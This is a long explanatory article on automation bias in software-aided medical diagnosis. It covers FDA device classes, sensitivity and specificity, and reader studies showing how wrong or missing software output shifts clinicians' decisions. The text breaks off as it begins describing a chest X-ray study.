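# Automation bias and use error when clinicians diagnose with the help of software

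## What is software-aided diagnosis, and how can its use go wrong?

In software-aided diagnosis, a clinician consults a computer program while working out what disease, if any, a patient has. The program takes in a measurement, such as a mammogram, an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) or the light that scatters back from a mole. It returns a mark on the image, a score or a suggested diagnosis. With most such products the clinician still makes the decision, so the accuracy of the final diagnosis depends both on how often the output is right and on how the clinician uses it.

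Clinicians over-rely on software when they follow its output even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they disregard correct output and are wrong themselves. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, counts over-reliance among the risks of a device. Its March 2026 Federal Register order on skin cancer devices, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, gives "overreliance on the device output" as an example of improper use.

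### One mole, from first look to referral

Suppose a 62-year-old man shows his family doctor a brown mole on his back that has changed since last summer. The doctor thinks it is probably harmless but is not certain, so she uses DermaSensor, a handheld scanner that the FDA authorised in January 2024 for physicians who are not dermatologists. She touches the tip to the mole, the device shines white light into the skin, and an algorithm analyses the light that comes back. One scan takes five recordings, according to *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection* in Dermatology Times. The screen then shows "Investigate Further", which means that she should refer the man to a dermatologist, or "Monitor", which means that he does not need one immediately.

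She still has to decide whether to refer the man. The FDA's conditions of use, which Innolitics reproduces in *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024), require her to weigh the result with everything else she knows, including how the mole looks. They allow her to scan only lesions that already worry her, not to screen a whole back. If the screen shows "Investigate Further", she can refer him or decide that the mole is a harmless growth of a kind she has often seen. If it shows "Monitor", she can send him home with a date to come back, or refer him anyway because the mole has changed.

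The two possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how soon anyone notices them. A needless referral leads to an extra appointment and perhaps a biopsy, which reveals the mistake. If the clinician sends a patient with melanoma home, nobody takes a biopsy, and the mistake can go unnoticed while the cancer grows.

In this story, the doctor formed an opinion before she saw the result and could then revise it. This workflow is called a second read, and the FDA defines scanners of this type as "adjunctive second-read" devices in its *Product Classification* database. In a concurrent read, the doctor can see the output from the start.

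### Software that detects, characterises or works alone

Detection software marks places for the doctor to examine. During a colonoscopy, for instance, it can highlight possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctor judges each highlighted spot and remains responsible for everything the software doesn't mark.

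Characterisation software helps to judge what a lesion is after someone has found it. Examples include DermaSensor and the radiology programs covered by the federal rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations. Under that rule, the software provides information about a lesion, and the clinical user decides on diagnosis and treatment.

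A few systems work alone. Sánchez cites a trial of one that examines the retinas of people with diabetes. Among 900 participants, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with diabetic eye disease and 90.7% of those without it. No specialist checked its readings at the point of care, so nobody could over-rely on them at that step.

Most diagnostic software for skin lesions is labeled "adjunctive", which means the clinician should treat its output as one piece of information alongside their own assessment, never as the diagnosis. In the Federal Register order, the FDA reasoned that standalone use would present greater risks, and its outside advisory panel thought a standalone device should have to meet higher accuracy thresholds. An adjunctive device can therefore reach the market with weaker output, on the expectation that a clinician will catch some of its mistakes. Clinicians can do this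 only if they have an independent view and are prepared to keep it. A doctor who refers every patient with an "Investigate Further" result, and nobody else, is no longer using the device adjunctively.

### How a device reaches the American market

US law divides medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Class I devices need only general controls, which are baseline rules for all devices, such as registration and honest labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA has enough information to write. Class III is for devices where the FDA lacks that information. Any type of device that came to market after 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically, however harmless it is.

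A class III device normally needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. The company submits evidence for its own device and a full description of how it manufactures it, and the FDA often inspects the factory before deciding. The FDA approved two earlier skin devices for dermatologists this way, MelaFind in 2011 and Nevisense in 2017.

*AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*, in Dermatology Times, describes De Novo as the route for novel devices of low to moderate risk. A successful request takes the device out of class III and creates a new device type that can include later products. DermaSensor took this route, and in May 2026 the FDA (2026) used it to place DeepView AI, a system for assessing skin wounds, in class II.

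The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, is for devices that resemble one already on sale. The company must show that its product has the same intended use as the older device. It must also show that the technology is the same, or that the new technology is as safe and effective and raises no different questions about safety. Review is typically quicker than for premarket approval. The March 2026 order opened this route to devices like MelaFind and Nevisense by moving them from class III to class II.

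Special controls are requirements that the FDA sets for a particular type of class II device, such as testing, labelling and data collection after sale. For the radiology software above, the eCFR rule requires companies to test the program on its own and to show that readers perform better with it. The label must explain how images are meant to be read with the software and when the software may fail.

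### Three kinds of accuracy

A program's accuracy with no clinician involved, called its standalone performance, is different from the accuracy of the clinicians who use it. Unaided accuracy is the clinicians' accuracy without seeing the program's output, and aided accuracy is their accuracy when they can see it. Researchers usually measure unaided and aided accuracy in a reader study, an experiment in which many clinicians judge the same cases with and without the program.

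Take 100 suspicious lesions, of which 20 are cancers and 80 are benign. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Cancers referred (of 20) | Benign lesions not referred (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone (standalone) | 19 | 16 | 95% | 20% | 35 |
| Doctor alone (unaided) | 16 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 56 |
| Doctor with software (aided) | 18 | 32 | 90% | 40% | 50 |

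Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly identified as diseased, which is 19 of 20 for this software. Specificity is the share of healthy or benign cases correctly identified as such, which is 16 of 80. The software rarely misses a cancer because it flags most of what it scans, and 64 of its 83 "Investigate Further" results are false alarms.

With the software, the doctor finds two more cancers but also sends eight more people to a dermatologist unnecessarily. Her sensitivity rises by ten points, her specificity falls by ten, and her total of correct decisions drops from 56 to 50. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment could reasonably call this an improvement. The table alone isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show how much worse one error is than the other. A brochure that printed only the sensitivity column would hide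 the increase in unnecessary referrals.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. If the software scores each lesion and displays "Investigate Further" above a low threshold, raising that threshold might leave only 14 of the cancers and 24 of the benign lesions flagged, which makes both sensitivity and specificity 70%. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (the share of benign lesions flagged) at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the points for the two thresholds here gives an AUC of about 0.71. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, but a doctor diagnosing a patient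 has to use a single threshold.

### Where clinician and output disagree

For any single lesion, the clinician's own opinion is right or wrong, and so is the output.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician's own view right** | They agree, and the decision is right. | They disagree. Keeping her view gives the right decision; switching is over-reliance. |
| **Clinician's own view wrong** | They disagree. Switching corrects the mistake; keeping her view is under-reliance. | They agree on the wrong answer, and nothing prompts a second look. |

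The doctor cannot see which cell she is in, only whether the software's output matches her diagnosis. When it doesn't, one of the two is wrong, and she has to work out which from the mole, the patient's history and what she knows about the device. Telling her to trust the software less would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A doctor who never changes her mind won't be misled by bad output, but she also won't benefit from good output.

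Both failures occur in the 100 lesions above. With the software, the doctor still misses two cancers, although the software misses only one, so she under-relies on it at least once by sending home a patient with cancer after an "Investigate Further" result. She also refers at least eight benign lesions that she would have left alone without the device, which is over-reliance if, as seems likely, false alarms changed her mind.

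Researchers divide errors of over-reliance by what the software did. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as referring a harmless mole because the screen showed "Investigate Further". An error of omission is missing something the software failed to flag, such as a polyp that a colonoscopy program did not highlight. Sending a patient with melanoma home because the device showed "Monitor" is harder to classify. The device failed to detect the melanoma, which suggests omission, but commission is the better label because the doctor acted on a reassuring result. Neither term covers under-reliance. Regulators have a broader category, use error, for any action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected.

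### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected flight crews. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They had pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation gave them chances to err. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming cues that had never been there.

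*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, tested cause and effect more cleanly. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

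Blind faith in the aid does not explain this well, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Undergraduates with no lives at stake are a weak stand-in for pilots or doctors, but the same pattern of better overall results with a new kind of error has also appeared in medicine.

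Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review *Automation bias* (2011), which focused on health care, found that clinical decision support mostly improved performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish primary care study, documented such errors in ordinary practice. Electrocardiogram software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 988 patients, and it was wrong in 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of the 89 false readings uncorrected, and 12 patients were wrongly given blood-thinning drugs. Because the researchers worked backwards from patient records, they could not tell how many of those 36 traces the same physicians would have misread without the computer's interpretation.

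## How often do clinicians follow software that is wrong?

Researchers test how much wrong output changes clinicians' decisions by running experiments in which they choose the cases and know where the software is wrong. In most of these experiments, clinicians do worse on the cases where the software is wrong. The drop ranges from one or two percentage points to about sixty, so an average would mean little. Its size depends on how experienced the clinicians are, whether they form their own view first, how many errors the researchers include and what the researchers count as following the software.

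### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, recorded the largest drop. Their 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

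| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists were relying on the software. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was influenced the inexperienced radiologists significantly more than either of the other groups.

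According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult, and a radiologist who got one wrong did not necessarily pick the suggested category. The inexperienced group gave wrong answers about 80% of the time, so they followed the suggestion at most about 80% of the time, and possibly much less often. An error rate of 30% is also high for software that was meant to pass as a working product. Sánchez ranks simulated reading experiments below demonstrated effects and treats their results as hypotheses for further research.

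### False alarms from real software

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes made by a commercial program. The program searches scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

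The three least experienced readers were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology. Without the program, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 judgements of these harmless spots. With the program's marks in view, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans in 21 instead of 9. Among the three board-certified radiologists, the number of certain judgements fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The three specialist neuroradiologists were certain 19 times both with and without the marks.

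The residents also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although in so small a sample that drop could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with the program, by about a quarter on average. A department head could decide that these gains justified the extra scans.

Kim and colleagues had told the readers to look at the program's marks before the scan, the reverse of a second read, so they had not yet formed their own opinion when they saw a false alarm. Two of the radiologists also said that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. The result for the patient would be the same as with automation bias, but checking the scan more carefully would not prevent it, because the doctor already disbelieves the output.

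In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three X-ray examinations each, from a set of 21 of the arm or hand. Participants first judged whether anything was wrong, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the software, and finally saw the software's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The software had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence.

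When the software's verdict was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the whole group's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. Only the gain was statistically significant. The losses were much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, possibly because participants had already committed to an answer. It may also be because the software tended to fail on easier examinations, where participants were more able to notice its mistakes. Before seeing any output, they were right 62.3% of the time on the examinations the software got wrong and 49.2% of the time on those it got right. The absolute figures deserve little weight because about four in ten participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone.

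### The right diagnosis and the wrong next step

A doctor can read a case correctly and still follow the software when choosing what to do next. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, gave a BI-RADS score, and then recommended a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up or routine screening.

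Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the software's estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For the cancers, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, the rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

When residents saw a wrong estimate but still gave the correct BI-RADS score, they recommended the next step that fitted the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only the diagnosis would have counted these errors as successes. The opposite combination, a wrong score with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

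The junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway, perhaps because they were no surer of their own judgement. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 3 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the sensible ones. The senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1. Every resident was given estimates, so the study compared bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. The residents also read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves, and two radiologists jointly decided what the right answers were.

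### Switching, anchoring and the clock

A stricter measure of over-reliance counts how often clinicians abandon their own correct answer for the software's wrong one, which researchers call a negative consultation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. The AI estimates contained real errors, made by a working program trained on one set of breast cancer images. It did well on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

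Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assessments with the software, participants switched to the software's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, which gives the study's automation bias rate of about 7%. The software still helped overall. Without time pressure, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

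The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the software was right and those where the participant was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where a participant had a correct answer and then saw a wrong one. But some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the software. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and someone who writes 24% one week might write 26% two weeks later without software. A second round without software would have shown how often that happens.

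These participants rarely swapped their own answer for the software's. More often they moved part of the way towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the advice made no difference, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. When a decision depends on a cut-off, partly following wrong advice can cause the same mistake as following it completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees the software's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, she has moved only halfway towards the wrong answer, but her estimate is now above the 25% cut-off, so the laboratory will run a test on a sample with too few tumour cells.

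Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a participant's final estimate depends on their own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the software's, with a weight of 0.44. Participants therefore moved almost halfway towards the software's estimate, whereas people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving about halfway can be sensible when the advice is good and independent, so anchoring is not always a mistake. However, participants also moved towards the software's poor estimates, though by less.

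Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. In those cases, however, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers had too few cases to test this difference. The full set of estimates provides better evidence, as participants moved their estimates significantly closer to the software's when they were short of time. The software's weight in the model was 0.48 under pressure and 0.41 otherwise. A countdown is a crude imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

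Older research found similar rates. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found rates of 6% to 11% for negative consultations in several medical fields, mostly in tasks without images. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate, from fields that include electrocardiograms and drug administration, that wrong decision support makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, clinicians who would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong by themselves would get about 25 wrong with the faulty support. This effect is far smaller than the one in the mammography experiment. Pooling also hides differences between tasks, and results from drug administration are weak evidence of how faulty software affects a doctor judging a mole.

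### When the software stays silent

Negative consultations are errors of commission. Researchers can count one only when the screen shows a wrong answer that the clinician can switch to, and there is no such answer when software fails to flag a tumour. This is one reason researchers have studied errors of omission less. To study omissions, they also need an unaided reading of the same case, since the clinician might have missed the tumour anyway, and they need cases of disease that the software missed, which are scarce if the software is accurate. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If a program missed one cancer in ten, researchers would have to review mammograms from more than 20,000 women to collect 14 missed cancers.

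In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without software and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas, while a camera tracked their eyes. The program had missed cancers in 14 of the mammograms, raised false alarms in 14, found cancers in 26 and correctly left 6 unmarked.

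On the cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. They also looked less actively, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. On the program's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, and their fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the program, but only two did when the program had put three false marks on it.

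These figures are harder to interpret because the unaided round always came first. Both changes could result from readers recalling fewer women, which leads to more missed cancers and fewer false alarms, so some general change between the rounds might explain part of the drop. However, Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that eye tracking showed the readers' search changed only on cases where the program was wrong, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. According to Hall, the researchers acknowledged that they tested one company's software, included few correctly unmarked cases, and used readers who were experienced in mammography but had little experience with AI.

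These results only partly support the idea that experience protects clinicians. Experience was protective in the aneurysm experiment and among the breast imaging residents. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the software fell slightly with each level of experience. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference: when software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time. But this comparison is based on only about ten of the study's 84 decisions, because the rest did not involve a wrong suggestion.

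In all of these experiments, the software put something on the screen that an expert could examine and reject. Taib and colleagues' readers had comparable expertise and rejected the false marks well, but they missed many of the cancers that had no mark. The radiologist Paola Clauser drew the same distinction in an editorial that Hall quotes. An expert knows what a harmless vessel loop or a normal patch of breast tissue looks like and can use that knowledge once something directs her attention there, but nothing directs her attention to a cancer the software has missed. This evidence comes mainly from ten readers and needs repeating, but it suggests that hiring experienced staff would protect better against false alarms than against missed disease.

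### A flawed chatbot and a dispute about the name

Language models can also mislead doctors by giving plausible reasoning along with an answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* describes the design, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

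Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger.

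Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the results cannot show whether it helped, but physicians still made many errors after 20 hours of it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated experiment in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely.

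Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling such results automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source can lower a doctor's accuracy. On this view, an error in a referral letter or from a confident colleague could have lowered the scores just as much, so the results don't show an effect specific to software. Qazi and colleagues' trial cannot settle the question because no group received the same errors attributed to a human.

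Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as the work of an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from AI, which is evidence against a special trust in machines.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI than if it came from a human. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so more of its mistakes were probably false alarms, which may have been easier to spot than missed cancers. The result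 therefore does not necessarily mean that the second readers were more sceptical of AI.

For errors of commission, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be largely right. Wrong advice misleads doctors, and there is little sign that it misleads them more because a machine produced it. Their argument fits errors of omission less well. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study searched the image less actively when the program had failed to mark the tumour, though they had received no false statement about the cancers they missed. This is close to what Mosier and colleagues originally meant by automation bias in pilots. A colleague's all-clear might have the same effect, and an experiment could test this by telling readers that a person had checked the same unmarked images. Whether the effect is specific to machines matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning about machines in particular is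 of limited use if doctors are just as easily misled by one another.

### Wrong output about skin lesions

In the best-known skin cancer experiment, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) had clinicians diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions with AI support. Good support improved their accuracy, and the least experienced gained the most. Faulty support misled clinicians at every level, including experts. This agrees with the mammography experiment, where very experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy, but not with the aneurysm experiment, where the specialists were not misled. For skin devices, it is sensible to assume that a dermatologist's expertise lowers the risk of over-reliance but does not remove it.

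A family doctor using DermaSensor, a handheld scanner, may be less able to catch a software error than the clinicians in any of these experiments. Radiologists can look at the spot a program has marked and judge it for themselves. The family doctor cannot interpret the scattered light herself, and the device gives her no location or feature to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the doctor was already unsure about the mole, her own impression gives her little reason to overrule the device.

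### What many planted errors do to the estimates

Errors are far more common in these experiments than most clinicians would expect from a product they use at work.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Did the same clinicians also judge the cases unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct ones | No |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Yes, at least four weeks apart |
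| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations | Yes, just before seeing the output |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of all evaluations | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | Yes, always first |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 mammograms | Yes, always first |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one of two groups | No |

Researchers have a practical reason for this. If the software failed on one case in 50, each participant would have to read hundreds of cases to meet a handful of errors. But a high error rate exaggerates the total harm. If software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the clinician's overall accuracy is

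(1 − *e*) × accuracy when the output is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong.

An error rate of 30% in the software's suggestions gives the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment an overall accuracy of about 62%, 18 points below their accuracy with correct suggestions. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, their overall accuracy would be about 77%, or 3 points below.

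People who keep meeting errors may become suspicious, so these experiments may underestimate how often clinicians would follow a rare mistake by software they trust. In Rainey and colleagues' study, average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after only three examinations. Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable program might not notice when an update makes it worse. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference to how readily physicians accepted the later ones.

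Expectations that clinicians bring to an experiment can also affect whether they follow the software. During the planning of *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot with a simulated system, a senior radiologist warned that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust a new product. Starting with ten correct suggestions, as in the mammography experiment, encourages trust instead.

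The mix of patients also distorts the results. Researchers include many extra patients with the disease in their test sets, because a realistic sample would contain almost none. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a higher proportion of cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing. The software's errors can also be unrepresentative. An estimate wrong by 40 percentage points is easier to catch than one that falls just on the wrong side of a cut-off.

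A test set with a high error rate is less realistic for missed findings than for false alarms. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If a program with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 1,000 people, 20 of whom have an aneurysm, it will flag 19 of them and 49 healthy people. Most of its flags are false alarms, so a test set in which half of the marked scans are false alarms is not far from ordinary work. Only one of the 932 people it does not flag has an aneurysm. A radiologist who uses this program will dismiss false alarms every week but may go for months without seeing an aneurysm that it missed.

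## Why can a clinician with the software be less accurate than the software alone?

A radiologist who dismisses the software's false alarms every week will sometimes dismiss a real aneurysm that it has flagged. This error, called under-reliance, helps explain why doctors who can see the output of a very accurate program are often still less accurate than the program.

### Counting the switches

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to refer a patient with a mole, and suppose that the clinician answers first and then sees the output. Only a disagreement gives her a reason to switch, and a switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. Her accuracy with the software is therefore

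aided accuracy = unaided accuracy − right answers abandoned + wrong answers corrected

A clinician's accuracy with the software is her unaided accuracy (the share of cases she gets right at first), minus the share in which she abandons a right answer after wrong output (over-reliance), plus the share in which she corrects a wrong answer after right output. The share she abandons equals the share of cases in which she is right at first and the software is wrong, multiplied by the rate at which she switches in those cases. The share she corrects is calculated the same way from cases in which she is wrong at first and the software is right. Under-reliance lowers the share she corrects.

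The two examples below use invented figures. They assume independent errors, meaning that the software is equally accurate on the lesions the clinician gets right and those she gets wrong.

| Illustrative figures | 100 malignant lesions | 100 benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 80 | 45 |
| Software right | 95 | 20 |
| Clinician right, software wrong | 4 | 36 |
| Clinician wrong, software right | 19 | 11 |
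| Share of disagreements in which she switches | 50% | 30% |
| Right answers abandoned | 2 | 10.8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| **Clinician right after seeing the output** | **87.5** | **37.5** |

On the malignant lesions, the software improves her accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, but she would have reached 95% by copying it. The aided clinician and the software give different answers only where she overrules it, so

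aided accuracy − software's accuracy = wrong output overruled − right output overruled

On the cancers, the clinician overrules the software in 2 cases when it is wrong and 9.5 when it is right, so she scores 7.5 points lower than the software. On the benign lesions, she overrules it in 25.2 cases when it is wrong and only 7.7 when it is right, so she scores well above the software, though below her own unaided score.

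The formula describes a second read, in which the clinician gives her own answer before she sees the software's output. In a concurrent read she sees the output while she examines the image, so she has no first answer to switch from, and the output may also change how she searches the image.

### Why the same habit helps with cancers and harms with harmless moles

Suppose the clinician switches equally often whether the software is right or wrong. The formula then becomes

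aided accuracy = unaided accuracy + switching rate × (software's accuracy − unaided accuracy)

Her aided accuracy always lies between her own accuracy and the software's, so she can never be more accurate than the better of the two. In the example, the software is better than she is on malignant lesions and worse on benign ones. If she switches to the software's answer in half of all disagreements, she gets 87.5% of the malignant lesions and 32.5% of the benign ones right. If she switches in three out of ten, she gets 84.5% and 37.5% right. Switching more often always raises her accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on benign ones.

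The clinician can't set one rate for cancers and another for benign lesions, because she doesn't know which she is looking at. She can respond to the direction of the disagreement, for example by referring a patient whenever either her own assessment or the software's output suggests cancer. If her errors and the software's are independent, she would then refer 99 of the 100 cancers but correctly leave alone only 9 of the 100 benign lesions.

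To do better on both groups, she has to recognise bad output and switch less often in response to it. If, on the malignant lesions, she follows 80% of the right output that contradicts her and 20% of the wrong output, she gets 94.4% right. But this depends on the software and the clinician missing different cancers. If the five melanomas that the software misses are all among the 20 that she misses, perhaps because they lack the usual dark pigment, the software could correct only 15 of her mistakes instead of 19, and her accuracy falls to 92%. Even a clinician who judged every disagreement perfectly would drop from 99% to 95%, because nothing alerts her when both are wrong.

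With a single switching rate, these shared blind spots leave the result at 87.5%, because they remove four chances to correct a mistake and four chances to be misled. They therefore reduce accuracy only for clinicians who can, to some extent, tell good output from bad.

### How much weight radiologists give to a prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists combine a program's predictions with their own judgment. 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without the program's probability for each finding, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy here means agreement with the consensus of five chest specialists.

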